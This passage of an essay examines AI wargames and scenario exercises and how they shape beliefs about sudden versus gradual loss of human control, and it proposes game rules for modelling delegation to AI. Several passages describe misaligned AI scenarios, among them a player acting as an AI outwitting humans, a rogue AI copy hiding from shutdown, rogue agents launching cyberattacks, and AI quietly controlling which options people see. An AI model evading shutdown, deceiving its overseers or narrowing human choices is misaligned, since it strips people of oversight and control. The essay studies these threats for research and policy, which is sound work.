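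This also weakens the comparison with Rubel's games, where red teams brought up political pressure because it was their only hope of winning. If no player gains from gradual delegation, no player has that motive to raise it, and there may be no proposal for an umpire to suppress. But some companies do gain from delegation, and a player could represent one that lobbies for more of it. The game would still leave out managers who delegate only to keep up with competitors.

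The possible responses differ too. Pettyjohn and Wasser recommend deterring Russia's violent tactics by showing that they would fail, but deterrence cannot work on a process that nobody directs. They think NATO cannot force Russia to give up its everyday tactics, so they recommend making the target countries more resilient. That advice applies better to gradual loss of control to AI. For example, a bank that keeps staff who can assess a loan is safer whether its dependence on AI comes from a hostile plan or from ordinary competition.

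In the Balkans game, most changes begin when someone plays a card. Instability is a partial exception, because it can emerge by itself in a country that is highly polarised and badly governed, and the Western teams must then use actions to restore order. In a game about gradual loss of control to AI, most of the change would have to come from rules like this, which take effect without a player starting them. The designer would then set the pace of events, which in the Balkans game depends largely on what Russia's player decides.

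## Whether games change beliefs about AI threats

Leaving slow change out of a game distorts beliefs only when players, organisers or readers assume that what happened in the game is what will probably happen in reality. An official who discovers during a crisis exercise that the ministry has no emergency contact at any AI company has learned something true, even if the crisis was unrealistic.

### From the table to published claims

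*AI 2027* is probably the most widely read scenario informed by tabletop exercises. The AI Futures Project states that it drew on more than a dozen of them, with hundreds of participants. The project has run its exercise more than 30 times, and its players have included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

"Informed" could mean several things. A writer could sensibly use a game to check whether a president would plausibly react as the plot requires. It would be much harder to defend treating the games as a sample of possible futures and writing the most common one. The acknowledgement doesn't identify which events came from games, and the scenario also drew on separate forecasts and on comments from hundreds of readers.

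*AI 2027* now also influences the exercise, which starts from its scenario. Most runs end with superintelligence, all of them include cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war. These results cannot confirm *AI 2027*, because the organisers take the pace of AI progress, the theft of the model and the race with China from it. Changing one premise can reverse the outcome. When the organisers made the American government unusually competent and worried about AI, it led an international pause and the humans won easily. When they gave those qualities to China instead, the AI systems won easily. One participant in both sessions attributed the difference to China's weaker leverage.

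In the Intelligence Rising study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues go further and advise companies and states to coordinate on safety instead of racing. They call the theft of AI models and research secrets one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in a race. They also suggest that governments explore nationalising AI companies early, and perhaps prepare the legal means for a president to act at short notice.

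The advice on nationalisation depends heavily on the facilitators' judgements. In the games, China took over its AI companies fairly easily and then coordinated well on safety, and the study concludes that nationalisation solves the coordination problem most effectively. But the facilitators decided how each attempt at nationalisation turned out, and they made American attempts pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or lawsuits by the company. The players who portrayed China came mostly from Europe and the United States, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players' confidence in a role means they portray it accurately. The recommendation could still be right, but the games add little evidence for it beyond what the facilitators already believed about American politics and what Western players believed about China.

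None of the recommendations deals with dependence on AI, which the rules did not score, although one mentions effects on trust and social stability.

Other organisers make narrower claims. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise four runs of a RAND exercise in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. They ask how the American government should respond to such an attack, so their conclusions do not depend on how likely one is. *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the account of the animal-welfare game in Warsaw, draws lessons for a movement from a single session. The organisers chose the players partly for their potential influence on the movement's direction, so even a small change in the players' beliefs could affect what many organisations do.

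Games can also reach people who never play them. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising, pledged up to £200,000 towards a documentary film based on its approach, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). About 150 people played in the 18 months the report covers, and a film could easily reach a thousand times as many. Viewers would see the dramatic outcome without the debrief, where a facilitator can explain which parts of the outcome came from the rules.

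### What players and facilitators report

Steven Adler, who played the AI system in a session of the AI Futures Project's exercise, wrote in the title of his account that a crisis simulation had changed his thinking. The account suggests that the change was limited, because he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He valued learning what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, though he admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. Spending an afternoon looking for ways to outwit a room of humans probably makes that danger easier to picture, but gradual disempowerment offers no equivalent role.

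A game can also prompt a player to question its ending. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, the writer describes playing a session in which the world's governments unplugged every server running a dangerous AI, but took a few months to do it. By then a copy was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone, and counted the game as lost. They relied on their shared judgement of what a superintelligence could do, which no rule or dice roll tested. The writer then asks whether one rogue system would be enough to destroy humanity, and notes that people who worry about rogue AI now talk more about coordinated failures.

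Another player, who represented China in a game, published general takeaways about how opportunistic political actors succeed. The player had planned only anonymous cyberattacks, but invaded the United States after the facilitator privately mentioned that other countries would condone military force. The takeaways therefore came partly from the facilitator's remark.

The best-documented changes in belief are among the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their concern about a race, and especially about a war it might provoke, has "grown significantly". They repeatedly saw the team in second place attack when the leader was about to deploy its most advanced AI. They also became more willing to accept China winning a race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

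These changes fit the critics' worry, since the facilitators, who had watched the most simulated crises, came to fear crises more. But their work on AI risk, the release of ChatGPT and worsening relations between the United States and China may also have changed their views during those years. Nobody recorded what similar researchers who ran no games came to believe over the same period.

Some of what the facilitators saw could reasonably change someone's mind. In almost every game, they explicitly offered the leading team the chance to delay deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. No team delayed, although many players knew the risks well. This is some evidence about how people behave under competition, but it is weaker than it looks, because deploying the AI in a game does no real harm and delaying means missing the game's climax.

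The facilitators say that large changes of belief are possible, and that playing through a path to a transformed world often works better than abstract discussion. They also say that many players arrive fairly confident about how AI will develop and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. If so, the game may make players less sure of their beliefs as well as more inclined to expect crises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that these are impressions formed during and immediately after games, and refer readers to a separate study that uses surveys and interviews.

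### The missing survey

That study would be the most direct evidence available. CSER says that the team surveys participants before and after the game, and promised academic publications "shortly". In its 2024 report, the charity listed a paper in preparation on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and acknowledged that the team had not yet formally published its findings from evaluations going back to 2019. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues still described the work as under way. The team does not appear to have published the results since.

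Small organisations that depend on volunteers and grants often publish slowly, so the delay is weak evidence about the findings. But the unpublished results matter to the designers, because one of the three purposes that CSER lists for the game is to make advanced AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to government and corporate policy teams. If the game succeeds, the survey could show whether slow dangers are among those that players come to find more plausible.

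A before-and-after survey would not be enough to separate the effect of the role-play from the effect of hearing about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk at Harvard, with no role-play, given to an audience that was already worried. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. If players of a four-hour game shifted by the same amount, the role-play might have added nothing. The Harvard figures also combine every kind of AI catastrophe, so they cannot show whether the audience came to fear sudden or gradual ones more.

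### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the question since the 1970s. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. If they are right, imagining an event once should make it easier to imagine again and therefore seem more likely.

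John Carroll tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. In a second experiment, University of Pittsburgh students imagined their football team having a good or a bad season. Of those who imagined a good season, 63 per cent expected an invitation to a major end-of-season game, compared with 40 per cent of those who imagined a bad one.

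Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found the same pattern when people imagined things happening to themselves, such as being arrested or winning a prize. In a test outside the laboratory, salespeople gave some householders information about cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying it. Later, 47 per cent of those asked to imagine it subscribed, against 20 per cent of those given information. This matters for games because the test measured a decision to spend money, while the other experiments measured only ratings on a questionnaire.

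The effect reverses when the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about vague or hidden ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the vague or hidden symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

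Gradual loss of control is harder to imagine than a sudden crisis, much as an inflamed liver is harder to imagine than a headache. If the result carries over to games, a crisis game could make sudden danger seem more likely. A clumsy game about gradual change could make gradual danger seem less likely than if nobody had played, because players who struggle to picture society losing control may conclude that it can't happen.

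Later experiments support the general effect but narrow down its cause. Levi and Pryor (1987) asked people to predict the winner of a televised debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. People changed their estimates when they considered reasons why one candidate would win, but not when they only pictured the win, which conflicts with the simplest reading of Carroll's result. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained how one outcome could happen became less biased towards it if they also had to explain a different one. These studies tested the same idea with new tasks rather than repeating Carroll's experiments exactly, and most are small by present standards.

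Expertise does not reliably stop people from judging an event more likely when details are added to it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, which includes it, yet the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. The invasion made the break more convincing by supplying a reason for it. A game adds details of this kind for hours, which could make its scenario seem more likely too.

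### How far the laboratory resembles a game

Players spend hours in a group and help write the story, whereas Carroll's participants spent minutes alone imagining an outcome that an experimenter had chosen. Players also give reasons throughout, because each team has to explain why its action would work. Levi and Pryor's evidence suggests that giving reasons should make a game more persuasive than simple imagining. Role-play can also make a remote danger feel closer. Scientists and observers of the international climate negotiations found climate tipping points more real and less distant after playing a game about them.

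Other differences probably weaken the effect. Many players of AI games have thought about the subject for years, whereas few students have a settled opinion about a disease they have just heard of. Players also know that the designers invented the situation, and in a good debrief they consider how else it could have gone, much as Hirt and Markman asked their participants to do. Several of the experiments concern things that happen to the participants, but someone who plays the president of China is imagining another person's life.

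The laboratory results therefore suggest that a vivid crisis game probably makes players think a crisis is more likely, at least that evening. They provide little evidence about how large the effect is in experts, and almost none about how long it lasts. A higher estimate for one imagined event also need not change how a person ranks several threats, because a game could make every AI danger seem more likely without changing their order.

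### How much one ending should count

A rational player should learn something from how a game ends, but much less than the experience may suggest. In an example with invented numbers, a player thinks the real danger is equally likely to be sudden or gradual. The game ends in a sudden crisis 90 per cent of the time if the real danger is sudden, and 80 per cent of the time if it is gradual.

Suppose 200 such games are played, 100 in a world where the danger is sudden and 100 in a world where it is gradual. Ninety of the first hundred end in a crisis, and so do 80 of the second. Of the 170 crisis endings, 90 (53 per cent) come from the world with the sudden danger, so one crisis ending should raise the player's belief in a sudden danger from 50 to 53 per cent. A quiet ending would be more informative, because only 10 of the 30 quiet endings come from that world, and the belief should fall to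 33 per cent.

Many games would not necessarily settle the matter, because they may not count as separate pieces of evidence. Each crisis ending multiplies the odds of a sudden danger by 90/80, or 1.125. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had ended in a crisis, and each did count separately, the odds would rise to about 158 to 1, and the belief to more than 99 per cent.

That calculation wrongly treats every game as a new observation of the world. The real danger can affect how a game ends only through what the designers, facilitators and players already know about it. The 43 games shared their core rules and facilitators, so the second game drew largely on the same knowledge as the first.

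In the extreme case, the designers' understanding settles every ending in advance. Suppose that if the real danger is sudden, there is a 90 per cent chance that they build a game that always ends in a crisis, and that if it is gradual, the chance is 80 per cent. The first crisis ending moves the belief that the danger is sudden to 53 per cent. The other 42 were then certain to follow, so they add nothing. The truth lies between the two calculations, because players and dice do vary. But we mainly learn how the game behaves from varying the players and dice, and we need different designers with different assumptions to learn much more about the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop AI games and compare results.

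Even if the games were independent, the answer would depend on the exact number of crisis endings, which nobody has recorded well. If 39 of the 43 games ended in crisis, the belief would be 86 per cent, but if only 36 did, it would be 35 per cent, because the seven quiet endings would outweigh all the crises. The facilitators' incomplete records could easily be off by three.

Exercises that open with a crisis give no evidence about how likely one is. Rich Girven reports that his team at RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Every session contains a crisis whatever the real danger is, so its occurrence should not change a participant's estimate of the odds. The sessions may teach officials a great deal about responding, but a participant who leaves thinking that a crisis is likelier needs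 some other reason to think so.

A player may have good reason to change their mind by more than three points if someone at the table makes a new argument or mentions a fact about data-centre security that the player did not know. The example covers only the game's ending, which is the part people are most likely to retell.

### A test that could settle the question

An organiser could test whether the format changes beliefs by randomly assigning similar groups to a crisis game or a gradual one. Both games would last the same time, use the same briefing on AI and offer a similar number of decisions. Each facilitator would run both formats, so that one facilitator's persuasiveness would not affect only one format. Other groups would hear a talk instead of playing, to separate the effect of the game from the effect of thinking about the subject.

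Before the game, every participant would rank a list of threats and divide 100 points among them according to how likely each was to cause the worst outcome. The list might include an AI system seizing power, a coup by people using AI, a war over AI and a gradual loss of human influence. Participants would do this again right after the game and six months later. They would also divide an imaginary research budget, because a change in beliefs matters most if it changes what people would fund.

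| Result after six months | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each format raises the threat that it depicts | People come to believe what they play, and the choice of games matters |
| Only the crisis format raises its own threat | Crises are easier to believe, and adding gradual games would not restore the balance |
| Both formats raise sudden threats | The players or the subject cause the shift, whatever the format |
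| Rankings return to where they started | Games have little lasting effect on beliefs about which threat is likeliest |

The gradual game would need careful testing first. If players found it dull, or struggled to picture it as the students struggled to picture an inflamed liver, the second result could reflect a bad game. A shift in either group would show that the format influences people, but not which group had moved closer to the truth.

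The trial would have to be fairly large, because people who play together influence one another. It could have 40 groups of eight, half in each format. If a fifth of the variation in how people's answers change lies between groups, the 320 players would provide about as much information as 133 people questioned separately. If individual answers typically shift by around 20 points in either direction, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the formats. With ten groups, the difference would have to be nearly 20 points.

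Forty groups would be a lot for a charity that ran about 20 games in 18 months, but RAND ran more than forty sessions in a single year. An organisation of RAND's size would mainly need to add a gradual scenario, assign groups at random and send out a questionnaire three times.

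## Rules that let a game represent gradual change

To compare crisis games fairly with gradual ones, designers need a gradual game that people can follow and want to finish. They can adjust the rules of an ordinary session in several ways so that slow change affects play even if the facilitator forgets about it. These adjustments have drawbacks, and some can make events in the game more sudden.

### Tracks that move by themselves

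The simplest device is a track that changes every turn unless players intervene. It suits economic delegation, because firms keep handing over work to AI whether or not ministers are paying attention. The stability score that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe in Intelligence Rising works partly this way.

A steady rate of drift may be too mild. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence, in which AI-run operations set a pace that people can match only by using more AI. A designer could represent this with a reliance track that rises by 1 a turn while it is below 4, by 2 from 4 to 6, and by 3 from 7 upwards. If the track starts at 1 and each action lowers it by 1, taking one action a turn from the beginning keeps it at 1. If players wait three turns, the track reaches 4, and one action a turn then only slows the rise, with the track moving to 5, 6, 7 and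 then 9.

This rule gives a single player control over a change that no single person controls in reality. The designer could require most teams to act in the same turn, so that with six teams the track falls only if at least four spend an action on it. Teams would then have to write down their actions before they talked, because six people around a table can agree in a minute on something that thousands of competing firms can't.

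A track that rises whenever players ignore it also builds in a forecast that the trend will continue unless someone acts. Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. To avoid building in that assumption by accident, a designer could add a die roll each turn that may trigger a setback, such as a costly AI failure or a fall in investment, and lower the track.

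### Turns that end when something has changed

Long turns leave room for slow change. *AGI development role playing game*, a set of instructions that a player wrote up after a session of Intelligence Rising, covers 15 years in five rounds of three years each. But turns of equal length can skip a threshold, as in the earlier example where AI's share of an economy's decisions passed 60 per cent in the middle of a turn. Varying the length of turns helps only if the designer knows roughly where the threshold is.

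A game can instead end each turn when the share has risen by ten percentage points. In that example the odds doubled every year from a share of 5 per cent, so the first turn would last 21 months, the second 11, and the next three about 8, 7 and 7. The facilitator would update players at 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 per cent. Players could therefore still act at 55 per cent, even though the designer had never marked 60 as special.

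Shorter turns should come with fewer actions, or players would be able to do more in the same amount of time just as the change sped up. Attentive players will also notice that the turns are getting shorter and guess why.

### Effects that arrive late

To represent cultural drift, a game needs a long delay between cause and effect. The facilitator can write an effect on a card, date it several turns ahead and read it out when that turn comes. Paul, Wong and Bartels (2020), in *Opportunities for Including the Information Environment in U.S. Marine Corps Wargames*, propose ways of creating delays that take different amounts of effort. An expert can judge how long to hold back messages and updates, a table can set the delay, or software can calculate it. The more realistic methods are harder to build and run.

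Delayed effects cause a problem when a game has a fixed number of turns. If a school reform takes four turns to affect anything, one begun in turn five of an eight-turn game has no effect before the game ends, so sensible players won't start reforms in the second half. The facilitator could give credit for unfinished reforms, or roll a die after each late turn to decide whether the game continues.

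Delegation often has immediate benefits and later drawbacks. Concordia University's *Concordia researchers design board game to explore AI ethics* (2026) describes Feed the Machine, a game that uses this delay. Players are media interns who gather resources to write articles, and longer articles earn more points. AI speeds up the writing, but a player who uses it draws cards for possible consequences, such as the spread of misinformation. Ethical choices slow a player down but can bring benefits later.

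Players can see others getting ahead with AI. Ann-Louise Davidson, who leads the project, says that at some point players stop questioning their choices and "start optimizing just to keep up". The game therefore creates competitive pressure without a scheming opponent. Her remark comes from a university announcement made before the planned pilot sessions, so it is a designer's impression rather than a finding.

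In Feed the Machine, the harms of using AI seem to fall mainly on the player who chose to use it, whereas in gradual disempowerment many of them would fall on people who made no such choice. A designer could represent this by putting the consequence cards in a common pile that affects everyone.

### Seats for voters, unions and journalists

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, by a game designer new to AI safety, describes a test of The Endgame, an AI game by D. Scott Phoenix. About 40 players took part over three rounds, and three of them represented ordinary people as a team called The Public. The team complained and worried for two rounds, then attempted a coup against the American government, but the game ended before anyone resolved it.

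The rules gave no team fixed resources, so the three players had no votes to cast or wages to bargain over unless they invented them. Players with nothing routine to do in their turn will probably look for something dramatic. Adding the public led to another sudden crisis instead of the slow change it should have brought to the game.

The designer suggests letting many spectators play the public, who could vote, hold small amounts of capital or found companies. Labour leaders and human rights leaders could also each control a group of people, although the designer admits that the public is the hardest part to model. A union leader who negotiates wages every turn has routine work to do, and the members' slowly weakening position would show up in the results.

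Journalist roles are a good way to represent changes in public opinion, because journalists influence what the other players know. In Watch the Skies!, a game for a large group, one player runs the global news network and writes briefings from interviews with the others. That player will naturally report a coup and leave out lending figures. Requiring every briefing to include the same few statistics would help, much as newspapers print unemployment figures even when the numbers are dull.

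Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Age of Intelligence* describes a game played in December 2024. Most of the 30 participants played in five teams representing major powers and technology companies, while others played alone as an environmental activist or an investigative journalist. The game had nine rounds in three hours, about 20 minutes each. The game master moved events along, at one point with a cyberattack that grounded all air traffic and so stopped teams from sending representatives across the room.

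Palha, Bouwer and colleagues recommend games of this size in *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education* for preparing students to handle complex social processes and conflicting interests. That use is reasonable, but an activist with 20 minutes between world events can't do much slow persuasion. The campaigners in *AGI × Animals Wargame* had the same problem. A player representing voters or campaigners probably needs a power that recurs on a fixed schedule, regardless of other events, such as an election every second turn.

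### Orders that take time to carry out

Civil servants influence policy partly by carrying out orders late or incompletely. Paul and colleagues say a military game may need to represent subordinates who act against a commander's wishes. They also suggest putting players at different levels of command in separate places and delaying the messages between them.

Perla and Markowitz recommend a chain in which players at the top set objectives, players below turn these into plans, and a third level carries them out. In an AI game, a minister could order a licensing scheme for AI models, and a player at the level below, who has five other orders to handle, would decide what to do about it. This takes a lot of people. The US Naval War College once used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators to run its Global War Game and keep the levels connected, but by 2009 it could no longer spare them.

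A queue of orders represents some of this without extra staff. Suppose a government issues two orders a turn and its ministries complete one, oldest first. The orders from turn four then take effect in turns seven and eight. In an eight-turn game, nothing ordered after turn four takes effect, so players have to decide what goes first.

If only governments have a queue, companies may win simply because the designer made governments slow. A more interesting version lets a ministry complete two orders a turn once it hands its casework to AI. Bureaucratic inertia then gives ministers a good reason to delegate, and the state becomes more dependent on AI by trying to govern faster.

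### Ending without a showdown

In Hedgemony, a RAND board game about defence strategy, the winners are broadly the players who increase their influence the most, so the game can end with a count instead of a battle. Players get a budget every year and spend points on building up or sustaining their forces, while event cards add surprises such as a terrorist attack. The Washington Times (2020) reports that James Mattis, then US secretary of defense, asked for the game to help his staff write the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and that the strategy's writers played it about 30 times.

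A score gives players a reason to care about the last turn even if nothing dramatic happens in it. It also sets their goals and, like the winning conditions in Intelligence Rising, could count a government as successful even if its citizens had lost influence. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* considers having no winning condition, which feels more scientific to the designer, but rejects the idea because players would find the game unsatisfying.

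A test of what people can still do without AI may suit gradual change better. In the last turn, the facilitator could announce that every AI system will be unavailable for a month and ask each team which of its services would continue. Teams that had kept trained staff could answer easily. The announcement is sudden, but its effect depends on choices the players made throughout the game, so the debrief would have to cover the early turns.

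### AI games about gradual change

No AI game with published rules appears to be about gradual disempowerment. At least one finished game covers sudden takeover. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announces a tabletop role-playing game about AI takeover. In the game's starter scenario, the players together act as an AI system in an unfamiliar environment that scores it on expressions of human happiness.

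*Feed the Machine* comes closest to representing economic dependence, although it is about one workplace and its makers had not yet released the printable version when they announced it in May 2026. BoardGameMatcher lists *AIvory Tower*, a card game about a university adopting AI. Four players, representing faculty, administrators, students and AI researchers, vote on questions such as whether AI should do the grading. Each has a personal goal, which may be to integrate AI fully, regulate it ethically or preserve tradition. These roles suit a game about delegation because none of them is a president, but each open vote is still an identifiable decision.

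Other projects address the subject but are not games in this sense. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports on a workshop in Washington in July 2026, where 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations considered two economic futures and worked backwards to what was worth doing that year. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* calls the two scenarios slow and fast. Participants could discuss a long decline in workers' bargaining power, but their own choices did not cause it, because the futures were written in advance. New Consensus' *CrashLab* is a computer simulator of job losses and falling demand.

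Few people design AI games, and it is easier to write rules for a story about a scheming machine than for gradual change, which may explain the gap. A game about gradual loss of control could still be possible.

### A small set of rules for delegation

A designer could start with a small set of rules, such as these invented ones. Each turn, a team gets 3 points, plus 1 for every function it has already delegated to AI when the turn starts. A function is a kind of work, such as assessing loans or checking tax returns. Delegating a function takes no points, but taking one back takes as many points as the team has functions delegated at that moment. Unused points expire at the end of the turn.

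Every delegation pays off at once, because the team has one more point in the next turn and in every turn after that. A team that has delegated eight functions has 11 points a turn instead of 3. If it then decides to take them all back, this is the fastest it can do so:

| Turn | Delegated at start | Points | Cost of taking functions back | Delegated at end | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
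| 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 2 |

Undoing eight delegations takes six turns. A team with five delegations starts at the fourth row and needs three. While a team has five or more, it can take back only one function a turn, because doing so leaves 3 points and the next function costs at least 4. With three delegations, the team has 6 points and can take everything back in one turn, at a cost of 3 + 2 + 1. Each delegation after the third therefore adds a turn to the withdrawal, while its benefit stays at one point a turn.

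While it withdraws, the team has only 14 points left for everything else over the six turns, compared with 66 for a rival that keeps its eight delegations.

Timing makes this worse. Suppose the game lasts eight turns and a team delegates one function each turn. After turn five, it has three turns left, exactly enough to undo all five delegations. If it delegates a sixth function in turn six, undoing all six would take four turns, and only two remain. The team has no obvious reason to stop at five, because its budget has risen every turn and nothing has gone wrong.

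*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some support for making delegation increasingly hard to reverse. As an organisation delegates more, its people may lose the knowledge and resources they would need to work without AI. It can keep the legal right to switch a system off but have no workable alternative. For example, taking back loan assessment is harder if the people who checked borrowers' accounts have left.

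According to the same analysis, independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions make stopping easier. A designer could let a team spend 1 point a turn on trained staff so that taking back a function never requires more than 3 points. Undoing eight delegations would then take four turns instead of six. Players will be tempted to cut this spending because they see no benefit until they need to withdraw.

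The rules can also show people losing bargaining power without anyone announcing it. The 3 basic points can stand for the work that people do, and a union player can cancel them for one turn by calling a strike. Before the team delegates anything, a strike removes its whole budget. After five delegations, the team keeps 5 of its 8 points during a strike, and after eight it keeps 8 of 11. The union has the same right to strike throughout, but the player can see that a strike removes a smaller share of the budget as the team delegates more.

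The numbers depend heavily on rules that a designer might choose without much thought, and none of this is evidence about real organisations. If points carried over, a team with eight delegations could save 11 points a turn, reach 44 by the fourth turn and spend the full 36 at once. A team with five would finish in two turns. The game can't show whether a real ministry can save up effort for a withdrawal by training staff before it switches anything off.

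### Whether players should see the track

Anyone who works through the table at the start will see that three delegations are easy to undo and stop there, or at least know the consequences of going further. Real managers have no such table. Players who see a track of any kind learn that reliance on AI matters and that somebody is measuring it. A change they might not have noticed becomes a decision about whether to spend a point. A game with a visible track can therefore show how people trade off a known danger against a benefit, but not whether they would have noticed the danger.

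Hiding the track creates the opposite problem. If the facilitator keeps the reliance score secret and announces in turn seven that the banks can no longer lend without AI, players mostly learn what the designer believes. They can't object to a rule they don't know about. If the secret rules had let points carry over, the facilitator would have told them they still had time.

Perla and Markowitz sensibly recommend giving players the information their real counterparts would have, with realistic delays and errors. A finance minister would know the unemployment rate a few weeks late, but would probably not know how many officials could still do their jobs without AI unless someone had tested them. The designer still has to judge what each person would know, but can write those judgements down for others to check.

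In some military games, only the control team has a complete map and each side has a partial one, an arrangement that Paul and colleagues recommend. An AI game could apply the principle in a similar way by letting each team see how many functions it had delegated, while only the facilitator knew the total. Five teams with two delegations each might all think they had been careful, although society had delegated ten functions. This represents diffuse change well, but the facilitator has to keep separate records, and players can work out the total by comparing notes.

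#### Noisy and misleading indicators

A designer can also add random errors to the track's reported value. Suppose reliance rises by 1 each turn, and the facilitator rolls a die before reporting it. On a 1 or 2 the reported figure is 2 too low, on a 3 or 4 it is correct, and on a 5 or 6 it is 2 too high. From one turn to the next, the reported figure falls a third of the time, even though reliance has risen. Over four turns it can't fall, and it stays the same only one time in nine.

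Players who keep a record of the indicator will usually see the trend, but those who look only at the latest figure will often be reassured. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux similarly says that the trajectory over time matters most. Designers have little evidence for deciding how much noise to add. With too little, players treat the indicator as a visible track, and with too much, it is no better than a hidden one.

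Teams could pay for an audit that reveals the true number. This makes measurement a choice, as it is for real governments, but players who see an audit on the list of actions will infer that something is worth auditing. Listing audits of several subjects, most of them harmless, would weaken the hint.

Some of the indicators players see should be accurate but misleading. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. A game could publish rising GDP and household income every turn and keep a sealed envelope containing the share of decisions that people make. Players would probably feel that they were doing well, but they might feel cheated when the envelope was opened, especially if no question they could have asked would have revealed the share.

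#### Options that disappear

Boudreaux and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could erode human agency. It may take over decisions that people used to make, or become in effect a member of the group that decides. The subtlest way is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but selects the options that people see. People would never know about the options it left out.

A card game can closely reproduce gradual loss of control to AI. Each turn, a team chooses from ten policy cards, but the facilitator secretly removes one card that would reduce the team's use of AI for every function the team has delegated to AI. The team still makes every decision. After the game, the facilitator shows the team the removed cards.

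Here the designer has to decide which options an AI system would leave out, and a system that served its users well might leave out none. The method also depends on a fixed set of cards, because players in a free-form game can propose whatever they like, and someone will think of the missing policy.

#### Revealing the rules afterwards

At the end of Feed the Machine, the players learn that their articles have been used to train an AI system, and then discuss responsibility and unintended consequences. A game about dependence could similarly end with a graph of the hidden track, marked with the last turn in which each team could have withdrawn in time. Players could then compare what they had overlooked with what they remembered worrying about.

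The surprise works only once, because people who have played will look for the hidden track next time and may tell their colleagues about it. Telling players at the start that some changes will go unreported makes the disclosure feel less like a trick, but it also makes them somewhat suspicious during play.

Disclosing the designer's assumptions doesn't remove them from the result, so the facilitator should also show how the result changes under different assumptions. This takes a few minutes with the delegation rules. A team with eight delegations needs six turns under the original rules and four if points carry over. Players who think the second version is more realistic can explain why, which moves the discussion to how ministries rebuild lost skills. The comparison is complicated because players might have delegated more freely if they had known they could save points.

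Running both versions would also help explain why players neglect slow change. Half the groups could play with the track on the wall and half with it hidden, under otherwise identical rules. If only the groups that can see the track act early, the others were probably missing information. If neither set of groups acts early, they had other priorities, and better indicators in the game would make little difference.

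All these rules take time to explain and run. Intelligence Rising has a version of about three hours, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work". Someone who had played both The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise commented that the first took an hour and a half and the second more than six, and that they had perhaps learned about as much from each. A designer with one afternoon probably has time for the delegation rules, one noisy indicator and a long debrief, but would have to leave out the separate rooms, the queue of orders and most of the extra seats.

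## Longer exercises, computer models and simulated populations

If an afternoon is too short to show slow change, organisers can run a longer exercise or track the change with something other than the facilitator's memory. Researchers studying Europe's forests tried a longer exercise in the 1980s, and later games have used computers to track the change.

### The policy exercise

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, wanted to help governments plan for environmental problems that develop over 30 to 100 years. Large computer models and expert committees had often been ineffective for this. The policy analyst Garry Brewer proposed the policy exercise, a new method based on free-form games, and *Policy Exercises* (Toth, 1988) turned his proposal into a working procedure.

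Toth recommends the method for problems in which no single authority makes the decisions, many actors pursue conflicting interests, and strong influences are outside any actor's control. Gradual loss of control to AI fits this description closely.

Preparation, the first of a policy exercise's three stages, takes three to ten months. A core group of scientists and policy people defines the problem, drafts the scenarios and interviews each participant for two or three hours. It sends out the manual in instalments because senior officials rarely read a thick one.

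The workshop lasts two to five days. In the basic version, teams of policymakers read forecasts that may contradict each other and write their policies for the next period, often a decade. A control team of experts adjudicates by working out what the policies achieve and describing the world at the end of that period. Meanwhile the policymakers make their own assessment, so everyone can compare it with the experts' conclusions.

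In the evaluation stage, the organisers write a "future history", an account of the whole period as a historian in its final year might tell it. They also test how much the story depends on particular assumptions.

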